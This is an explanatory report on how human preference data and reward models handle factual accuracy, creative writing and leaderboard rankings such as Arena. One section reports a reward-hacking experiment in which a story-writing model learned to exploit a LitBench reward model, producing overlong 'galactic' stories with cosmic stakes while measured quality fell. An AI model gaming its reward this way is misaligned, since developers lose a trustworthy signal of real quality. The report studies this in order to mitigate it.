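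Later studies support the general pattern. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from AI responses and then rated about 29,000 of them. On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness. But among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal wording were at least as closely linked to participants' ratings as text features designed to match the qualities in the survey. Those features came from the text alone, so they don't show how much a false statement lowered a response's rating.

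*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked facts in a small sample of 50 responses. Twelve made factual claims, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the chatbot until it made something up.

### Unnoticed or outweighed

Raters might fail to notice an error, or they might notice it and still prefer the response for its style. A false answer can therefore score higher even if every rater cares about accuracy. Suppose raters compare two answers to the dosage question, one that gives the right figure hesitantly and one that gives a wrong figure confidently. Of the raters who notice the mistake, 95% prefer the right answer, but 70% of those who don't notice prefer the confident one. If only 20% notice, the right answer wins 43% of comparisons, and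 its Bradley-Terry score is 0.28 below that of the wrong answer. The right answer scores higher only if more than about 31% notice. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

The gap between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' error rates is strong evidence that people miss errors, since those workers only had to mark errors, not weigh them against style. Some evidence also suggests that people give errors more weight once they look for them. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the overall ratings from workers who also checked for errors were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the ratings from people who had not seen the checklist. But someone who dislikes a response may mark more errors in it, which would produce the same pattern.

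Other evidence suggests that people reward accuracy when they can perceive it. Chen and colleagues found that participants who placed a higher priority on a quality tended to favour models that other people thought were strong on it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw two answers to a question along with background information. They preferred one answer in 57 cases, and in 41 of those (72%) their choice matched a language model's ranking of the answers by correctness. They called another 39 pairs equally good. The sample is small and a language model judged correctness, but the result suggests that giving raters the relevant facts can help them reward accuracy.

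People may still sometimes knowingly choose style over accuracy. To measure how often they do, researchers could tell half the raters which statements were false and compare their choices with those of the other half. The distinction matters because better information would help raters who miss errors, but if raters knowingly prefer a charming falsehood, the developer has to decide whether to overrule them.

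### Ratings against rankings

Hosking and colleagues asked for ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Comparisons might expose errors better, because two responses that contradict each other give the reader a reason to check. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two methods agree. Some crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and others compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. For 500 pairs, the researchers compared the preference implied by the ratings with the direct choice.

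| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Human ratings and rankings therefore gave different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs. GPT-3.5's ratings and rankings of 42,000 pairs disagreed almost as often, at 58%. Most of the human disagreements involve a tie, which is likely on a seven-point scale when about 80% of responses score above 4. But even when both methods produced a winner, they favored opposite responses about a third of the time. The 40.6% agreement is poor, since unrelated ratings and rankings with the same share of ties would have matched on about 33% of pairs.

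People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Ratings and rankings agree about 63% of the time when scored the same way, so differences between workers could explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two methods. However, the ratings and rankings each combined several workers' judgements, which should have removed some of the noise. Different people did the rating and the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves.

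The choice of method also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. When people compared the chatbot's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When people rated the responses separately, the gain over using no reward model was 5.0 points with the one trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on rankings, so the advantage of rankings disappeared.

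These results give some reason to doubt that collecting more ratings would lead to the same order as collecting more rankings, as it should if both were noisy measurements of one true score. The workers' explanations do not show that either method is better at catching errors. In one case, rankers favoured accuracy while raters rewarded a denser response. In another, rankers favoured the denser response, and raters marked it down for not following the instructions.

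### How RewardBench 2 tests accuracy

Testing whether a reward model favours true answers requires a standard other than preference. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is such a test. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In every domain except Ties, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones.

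| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Right answer | Wrong answers |
| Safety | 450 | Declines an unsuitable request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different one |
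| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Wrong answers |

For the Factuality prompts, the researchers collected ordinary responses from several language models and told models to write others with subtle mistakes. One wrong answer about cricket included a made-up "bat-smacking bonus". GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. They checked only a sample of the rest by hand, so a response could still count as accurate if both models missed its error.

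Reward models were worse at detecting natural errors than deliberate ones. A high score on other tests that contain only inserted errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model catches the mistakes that chatbots make. RM-Bench's chat questions are one example, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

The table below gives results for some of the leading models. Skywork and the Allen Institute's model are ordinary reward models, and the other three are language models used as judges.

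| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, 72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Allen Institute, 70B | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

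Newer reward models do not always do better. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares training methods, and its best overall result is 74.4. Performance in one domain can also drop sharply during further training. In *VERA* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge ended up scoring 49.6% on held-out Safety questions. A short round of additional training on 900 comparisons then raised this to between 80.6% and 86.9%.

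A single score can evidently carry a lot of information about accuracy. The small reward models trained on HH-RLHF did little better than guessing on Factuality, but the best models here score above 84%. Training data seem to explain part of the difference. Malik and colleagues trained five 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on each of two datasets, and those trained on Tulu scored 8 to 13 points higher on Factuality than those trained on the other. But GPT-4o supplied both Tulu's preferences and the first labels for the Factuality test, so part of the advantage may come from agreeing with GPT-4o.

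Predicting human preferences is a different skill from recognising correct answers. Across 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 with scores on a test of predicting real users' votes, but only at about 0.46 without three very poor models that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. A reward model that predicts votes well may therefore be only moderately good at recognising correct answers.

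### Equally right answers

The Ties domain tests whether score gaps have sensible sizes. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, seven answers are equally right. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring right answers.

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap among right answers | Gap between right and wrong |
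|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Second | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Both of these invented reward models score the right answers above brown, but only the first passes the second part of the test. If a chatbot is trained on the second model's scores, with all four answers equally likely at first and a penalty of β = 1, the exact solution makes red about 55 times as likely as violet, but violet only 1.6 times as likely as brown. The chatbot would learn an arbitrary preference for red much more strongly than it learned to avoid a wrong answer. With the first model's scores, red would be 2.2 times as likely as violet, and violet 5.5 times as likely as brown.

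The same principle could apply to tone. If two answers are equally accurate, a confident one might reasonably score a little higher, but the advantage should be smaller than the penalty for a factual error. The Ties prompts mostly compare right answers that differ in content, so a model could pass them and still overvalue confidence. Scores on Ties don't closely follow the overall ranking. The Allen Institute's 70-billion-parameter model got 88.3, while Skywork's model, which has a much higher average, got 81.2.

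### Checking facts separately

Developers could instead check facts with search tools, computer programs or reference answers, and ask people only about qualities such as tone and clarity. This works well when a problem has one short answer that a program can recognise. It also avoids relying on raters who can't check the answer themselves, a problem that affects votes on mathematics answers too.

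Automatic checking makes mistakes even in mathematics. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used the most common answer from several models as the reference. Programs handled rounding, different units and long answers poorly. A language model that compared responses with the reference also made mistakes, so the researchers checked every maths question by hand.

Open-ended responses are even harder to check because there may be no reference answer, and a reference can itself be wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found false statistics in chatbot responses that reputable sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, had also repeated. Most of the conversations it examined were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals, and contained little to fact-check.

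Even with a perfect fact-checker, a developer would still have to decide how much an error matters. Malik and colleagues faced a similar problem with precise instructions. They could not say in general whether a poor response that obeys a rule is better than a good one that breaks it. They avoided the question by taking all the responses to each prompt from the same model, so that quality would be similar. A developer training a chatbot can't avoid it, because the responses compared in training will differ both in quality and in how well they follow instructions.

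Penalising every false statement also encourages a chatbot to say less. In the experiment with hidden instructions, the cautious outputs had fewer factual errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Suppose a long answer makes nine true and useful statements and one false one, while a short answer makes only three true ones. If each true statement adds 1 point and each false one subtracts k points, the long answer scores higher whenever k is below 6. A k below 6 may be reasonable if the false statement is an opening time in a list of sights in Lisbon, but k should be far higher if it is the maximum dose of a painkiller.

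## Scoring creative writing

Readers' judgements are the only standard for a comic poem or a short story, whereas an answer about drug dosage is right or wrong whatever readers think. Researchers therefore test a reward model on creative writing by checking how often it gives the higher score to the text that people preferred. The results of two such tests seem to conflict. In one, ordinary reward models did little better than guessing, and the best results came from a model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In the other, ordinary reward models did well, and written reasoning lowered accuracy.

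### Pairs without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise the better written of two texts when neither contains errors. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to speeches and product manuals. Two creative-writing instructors drafted the tasks, and a language model expanded them. One task asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which now serves as a cupboard. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each task.

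An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, graded the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, and a 1 formulaic. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the grades differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

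The length check was loose. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A model could have got some pairs right just by favouring the longer text. The annotators also considered whether a text followed the instructions and made sense, so their grades reflected more than taste.

Ying and colleagues tested four reward models that output only a score and three generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving a verdict.

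| Reward model | Writes reasoning | English | Chinese | English fiction | English non-fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, 7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% | 33.9% | 59.6% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 54.8% |
| Skywork, 8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 60.6% |
| Skywork, 27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% | 33.9% | 59.6% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek, 7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek, 14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
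| RM-R1 Qwen, 7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% | 89.6% | 91.4% |

The score-only models averaged 52.7% over both languages, where guessing would get 50%. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for generative models, but that figure is one model's result in English. The three generative models averaged about 65% over both languages, and the weakest did worse than RM-Mistral, a score-only model. Ying and colleagues also asked 14 general-purpose language models to pick the better text and justify the choice. These averaged about 54%, and the ones designed to reason at length did no better than the others, so writing out reasoning is evidently not enough to pick the better text reliably.

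The score-only results also have problems. Nvidia built AceMath to score maths solutions, so its failure on poems is no surprise. AceMath's English results also match those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both models' English results raises the score-only average only to 54.7%, so the score-only models still did poorly. But without those results, the paper's claim that the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than smaller ones rests mainly on the Chinese results.

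Accuracy varied widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, the larger Skywork model got 81.8% and AceMath got 18.2%. But nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of 1/11, so the genre probably had only 11 pairs. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score at least this far from 50% about once in 15 tries.

The results for Chinese promotional writing, which seems to have had more than 100 pairs, are harder to attribute to chance. All 14 general-purpose models scored below 50%, ranging from 28.0% to 47.5%. If they had been unable to tell the texts apart, some should have scored above 50%. They may instead have all given higher scores to a style that the annotators marked down.

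### Stories that Reddit preferred

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users post story ideas, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better.

The researchers cleaned the data because upvotes depend on more than quality. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner of each pair needed a lead of at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, so that its lead could not come from having been online longer. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

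Cleaning the data mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at about 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without length balancing, levelled off at 70% and usually favoured the longer story. The much smaller cleaned set gave better results than either.

The best Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the cleaned pairs reached 78% accuracy. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models got between 56% and 60%. A generative model trained to name the better story without explanation also reached 78%, but one trained to write its reasoning first reached only 72%. Fein and colleagues trained the reasoning model on explanations from GPT-4.1, which got 70% on the same test, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's judgements as well as its way of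 arguing.

These pairs also tested more than error detection. The researchers read 50 of them and found that bad grammar seldom explained the result. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while losing stories were often dry or confusing.

### Learning one community's taste

The two sets of results are compatible because the reward models were trained differently. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of choices by users of one forum, then tested them on later choices from the same forum. Ying and colleagues tested existing models and trained none of them on the annotators' choices. A score-only model can evidently predict literary preferences when its training data include them. A model trained on general preference data may not learn the taste of a particular group of readers.

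A reward model trained on Reddit data may predict other readers' preferences poorly. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 British and American crowdworkers chose between the two, they picked the reward model's favourite 57% of the time and its least favourite 41% of the time. This is weak agreement for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Both the writers and the readers differed from those on Reddit, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. Ying and colleagues didn't test this reward model on WritingPreferenceBench, which would have shown more directly how closely Reddit users' taste matches that of trained annotators.

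One later result seems to count against score-only models, even those trained on stories. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, asked professional screenwriters to judge 500 pairs of story continuations. A generative reward model agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of the pairs, compared with 54.1% for a score-only Bradley-Terry model of the same size. According to the appendix, the training preferences for both came from language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with the screenwriters on only 60% and 62% of the pairs. But the generative model was also trained on screenwriters' judgements of more than 4,000 other pairs, and it is unclear from the paper whether the Bradley-Terry model was too, so the difference could come from the training data rather than the type of model.

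In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model that writes criteria for each prompt before judging the responses, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. They used the LitBench training pairs and about 6,000 pairs of Chinese greetings. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training, so it already had most of its advantage over guessing before it was trained. A newer base model could explain the small gain over the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached.

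Training still uses a single number when a generative model reasons about its judgment. Both of these models compare two stories, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each. Wei and colleagues compare each story with a randomly chosen response to the same prompt and give it +2 if it wins and −2 if it loses. Its average reward therefore depends on the share of other responses it beats. Li and colleagues do something similar with +1 and −1. They credit their results to rich feedback on several aspects of a story, but the chatbot's training uses only the verdict, so a story that wins for its plot gets the same reward as one that wins for its dialogue.

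Wei and colleagues also added rules for different kinds of prompt. A long story loses 5 points if the model does not write a plan first, and a short text such as a poem loses 5 points if it does. A winning poem with a plan therefore scores −3, below the −2 for a losing poem without one, so the developers' view on planning poems always outweighs the preference that the reward model learned.

### The ceiling on accuracy

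An accuracy of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy that any model could reach. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of readers prefer one story and 30% the other. A model that always picks the majority's favourite still disagrees with a randomly chosen reader 30% of the time. How the researchers label and select the pairs changes its accuracy:

| How researchers label the pairs | Best possible accuracy |
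|---|---|
| One reader's choice | 70% |
| Majority of three readers | 78% |
| Three readers, keeping only unanimous pairs | 93% |

The readers have the same tastes in all three rows. Ying and colleagues selected pairs on which annotators agreed and gave clearly different grades, so the highest score a model can reach should be higher than for randomly chosen pairs. They measured agreement while training the annotators but published no figure, so it is unclear whether a model at 81.8% has nearly reached that limit or still makes many avoidable mistakes.

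LitBench has no measured ceiling either. In its closest pairs, one story had 14 upvotes and the other had 10. If 24 readers each upvoted one of two equally popular stories at random, one story would lead by at least four votes more than half the time. Wider leads are more reliable, but upvotes also depend on who sees a story and on what others have already upvoted. Wei and colleagues reached 80.7%, which suggests that the ceiling is above 78% but doesn't show how far above.

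Other evidence on agreement is mixed. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. Li and colleagues cite recent work that found low agreement among people judging creative writing. The simplest way to find a benchmark's ceiling would be to have a second group of similar readers judge the same pairs. If they matched the labels 80% of the time, a model that matched them 78% of the time would do about as well as the second group. Many of the model's remaining errors would be differences in taste, which one score per story can't resolve.

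### Training a chatbot on the score

A reward model that predicts readers' choices well can still be a poor training target, because training produces stories unlike those the reward model learned from. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter language model using the prompts and Bradley-Terry reward model from LitBench. During training, a separate language model used 22 criteria to give stories a mark out of 100.

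The reward model's scores rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the separate score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts had risen from 1% to 59%.

In a second run, another language model looked through 32 stories every five steps for faults that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a rule against each one it found. Every story then lost half a point for each rule it broke. The rules give a fairly detailed picture of bad writing that scored well:

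- Stories ran far past 2,000 words, with several epilogues that repeated the theme.
- The stakes grew to cosmic size. In one story, a sheep was a "world anchor" that kept a continent from being destroyed.
- Characters delivered long philosophical lectures, and sceptics changed their minds after one short speech.
- A last-minute revelation showed that the hero's harmful act had secretly saved many lives.

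Several of these look like exaggerated versions of things Reddit readers might enjoy, such as a surprising twist. The excessive length is harder to explain, because Fein and colleagues had balanced the lengths of winners and losers. But they had excluded stories of more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), so the reward model had no examples of how readers react to longer ones.

The final mark was 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without them. The same language model wrote the penalties and gave the marks, so part of this improvement may reflect its own preferences. Using the same model for both can't explain the fall from 58.9 to 54.8, which happened without penalties, but the evidence that quality fell still comes from one model's marks.

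### The value of variety

Part of the problem in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues was that nearly every prompt led to a story about a galactic empire, although such a story may be a good answer to one prompt. Similarly, when they trained a model to write a counsellor's replies, the share that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a reward model that scores it alone has no basis for giving it a lower score.

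This loss can occur even when readers agree and the ranking has no mistakes. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a bedtime story every night. Her child rates any dragon story 9 and any other story 8, and these ratings are correct for each story on its own. Seven dragon stories total 63, while three dragon stories and four others total 59. But by Thursday the child is tired of dragons and would have preferred the mixed week. No set of scores for single stories can represent this, because the value of Thursday's story depends on the stories the child heard earlier that week.

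Ordinary training has the same limitation, because the average score is highest when every response is of the top-scoring kind. The KL penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety, but it preserves dull variations as readily as interesting ones and can't add variety that the starting model lacked. Even when two poems are on a par and score equally, training may eliminate the one that the starting model rarely wrote. Training can also magnify small majorities, so a slight preference for dragons may lead the model to write about little else.

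Researchers disagree about how similar chatbots' responses have become. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined open-ended requests from real users and reported that responses to the same request were very similar, whether they came from one model or several. In its best-known example, it reported that responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used several methods, including sorting the metaphors by what they compared time to, and did not find two clusters. They also criticise the baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will almost always be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, even if two very original people wrote them. With a more demanding baseline,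 much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same prompt, but some remained. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

Even clear similarity between released chatbots would not show that reward models caused it, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The spread of "galactic" is better evidence of a causal link because it happened during training on a creative-writing score, though it was observed in only one run with one reward model.

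Developers could reward variety directly by scoring several responses together. Methods such as GRPO already generate a group of responses to each prompt, so developers could add points for a story that differs from the rest of its group. The reward would then depend on the other stories as well as on the prompt and the story, so it would no longer be a score r(x, y). Developers would also have to judge how large to make the bonus, because a model could earn it most easily by writing strange stories.

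Users can get some variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of responses. If a user asks for five different poems about a headache and gets them in one response, a rater can see that they share a joke, and an ordinary score can penalise the repetition. But if five users each ask for one poem and all get that joke, each rater sees only one poem and may find it funny.

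## One leaderboard for every kind of prompt

Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Unlike a reward model, which scores single responses, Arena scores whole models. Its main ranking pools the votes on every kind of prompt into one score per model, so the more common kinds of prompt count for more. If visitors ask for code more often than poems, skill at coding raises a model's score more than skill at poetry does, even though nobody decided that code matters more.

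### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models that the site has picked. She can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site then reveals the names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

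Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with one number β for each model:

P(model A beats model B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

This is the formula that developers use for reward models, except that it leaves out the prompt x, so a model has the same β for a sonnet as for a tax calculation. Arena reports the results on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for text using 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, and the model in tenth place had 1,501. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would beat the tenth model only about 54% of the time. Because the gaps are this small, a modest change in the mix of prompts could change the order.

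Suppose model X wins 60% of its votes on coding prompts and 40% on writing prompts, while model Y wins 48% and 56%.

| Share of prompts (coding, writing) | X's overall win rate | Y's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| 30%, 70% | 46.0% | 53.6% |

X leads when coding makes up more than 4/7 of the prompts (about 57%), and Y leads when it makes up less. The lead can therefore change even if the models and voters' opinions of them stay the same. Unlike a simple average of win rates, a Bradley-Terry score accounts for the strength of each opponent, but it depends on the mix of prompts in much the same way.

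### What visitors ask

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had a language model summarise the topic of each prompt, grouped the summaries into 400 clusters, and sorted the clusters into 53 categories and eight broader ones, with some corrections by hand. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. LMArena's own *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports 26% coding, 12% creative writing and 7% maths for the later part of this period.

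Some votes carried little information about quality. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". The two replies to these often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with about 73% over the whole dataset. Another 205 prompts asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known test of chatbots. In July 2025, Arena announced stricter limits on repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes. The filter matches identical prompts, so it may miss reworded ones.

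Arena does correct for how often each model appears. It shows visitors the stronger models more often, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, and gives frequent match-ups less weight to compensate. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no similar correction for kinds of prompt. Such a correction would be harder to design because there is no neutral mix of prompts to aim for. Even the effect of equal weights depends on how the categories are drawn. Three of the eight broad categories that Jung and colleagues used are about software, AI or computer infrastructure, so weighting all eight equally would raise the share of these topics from about 30% to 37.5%. A different set of categories could lower it.

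The mix of prompts also changes over time. Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from these. They involved longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena adjusted its calculation for two biases in the new votes, including one towards the response on the left. It mentioned no adjustment for the change in prompts, so coding probably gained weight in the overall ranking.

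Even if the mix of prompts matched everything people ask chatbots, the leaderboard would weight each kind of prompt by how common it is rather than how important it is. A vote on a joke counts as much as a vote on a drug dosage, apart from the corrections for how often the models appear.

### How rankings differ between topics

Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate within each of the 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

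| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

These are the three highest and three lowest results, so only two of the 53 categories fell below 0.76. The overall ranking is a fair guide to most topics, at least for telling strong models from weak ones. But someone choosing a chatbot usually wants to know which of the strongest models to use, and a correlation across 53 models of very different strength can be high even if the top few change order.

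Three of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the top five for data processing, but none was in the overall top 20. A user who wanted help with spreadsheets and went by the overall ranking would have passed over all three. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

To find out why Claude did well, the researchers gave a language model pairs of winning and losing responses and asked it to explain the results. It attributed Claude's wins to handling structured data correctly and precisely. This is weak evidence, because the language model was told which response had won and could have produced a plausible explanation for either result.

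Some of the variation between categories is probably noise. Each category has far fewer votes than the whole dataset, and random errors lower the correlation even if the models' true order is the same. The researchers adjusted the win rates for small samples, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. They also sorted the prompts again using different numbers of clusters. Each time, they separated the categories that differed most from the overall ranking from those that differed least, and 86% of the prompts they compared stayed in the same group. The broad pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend much on how they drew the categories, though the exact figure of 0.60 may.

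### Right answers and disputed questions

Jung and colleagues also looked at maths problems with one right answer and at political or historical questions on which reasonable people disagree.

GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 maths problems with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged both responses to each problem, and the researchers kept the 2,143 problems on which the two judges agreed. In 23% of these, only one response was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67%, both responses were correct, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

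Voters tended to go wrong on complex formulas and on precise calculations such as taxes and discounts, where a mistake is easy to overlook. The 74% figure depends on the AI judges, which can all make the same mistake. It also excludes the 630 problems on which the judges disagreed. If those problems were harder than the rest, voters may have done worse on them.

Voters can reasonably prefer one correct response to another, since one may explain the solution better. But most of the votes were of this kind, with roughly 800 favouring one correct response over another and only about 360 favouring a correct response over an incorrect one. A model's maths ranking can therefore depend more on how it explains its answers than on how often they are right, if voters consistently like its style. As models make fewer mistakes, votes that reward correctness will become even rarer.

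Voters' preferred style is less clear. When both responses were correct, GPT-5.2 labelled 50% of the winners as concise and 48% as elaborate, meaning they added context beyond the answer. Some voters may prefer short answers and others long ones, or the best length may depend on the problem. The researchers didn't compare these figures with those for losing responses, so they can't show that either quality helped a response win.

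Three language models classified 1,158 of 2,895 prompts about history and geopolitics as involving a political or historical dispute. They also labelled each response by whether it presented several viewpoints, and only 6% of responses did not. Most of these took a side, but the label also covered propaganda and evasion, such as refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The labels agreed fairly well with the majority view of three human reviewers (0.73), and better than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.58).

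Voters picked a winner in 81 comparisons where only one of the two responses presented several viewpoints. They chose the one-sided response 54% of the time. With so few votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 65%, so voters may slightly prefer balanced responses or clearly prefer one-sided ones. Kimi K2, the model that gave one-sided responses most often, ranked 16 places lower on these prompts than it did overall. This was the largest drop of any model, though it is also based on a small sample.

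Jung and colleagues conclude that a pooled ranking may favour models that share the views of the largest group of voters. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it because it has no data on voters' beliefs. A voter who chose a one-sided response might like direct answers or might agree with that side. If half the voters supported each side and always chose responses that took their side, one-sided responses could win about half the time even though every voter cared a great deal.

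### Separate leaderboards by category

The most direct response to the problem is to publish more than one ranking. Arena has separate leaderboards for coding, maths, creative writing and other kinds of text prompt. In November 2025, it added eight for occupational fields, including medicine and law, and one for the 5.5% of prompts that it considers most expert. In the invented example, X would lead the coding leaderboard and Y the writing one, and readers could use whichever they needed.

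Each category still mixes different kinds of prompts. A medical leaderboard can combine questions about dosages with requests to explain a diagnosis gently, and different models may be best at each. Narrower categories would separate them, but each would have fewer votes, so its scores would be less certain.

A category also depends on the software that sorts the prompts. When LMArena tested its classifier for prompts that require following detailed instructions, only 57% of the prompts it had put in that category belonged there, judging by labels from four larger models. A replacement raised this to 89%, but it found only 70% of the prompts that belonged, whereas the old classifier had found 89%. The category's share of prompts fell sharply after the switch. A model's rank in a category can therefore change because the classifier has put different prompts in it.

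Scores in different categories aren't comparable either. As with a reward model's scores for one prompt, only the differences between models are meaningful, so LMArena has to set the overall level by convention. In its charts of scores over time, it always gives an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, 1,114 points. Suppose another model has 1,500 points for coding and 1,450 for creative writing. Its lead over Mixtral is larger in coding, but that could be because Mixtral is weak at coding.

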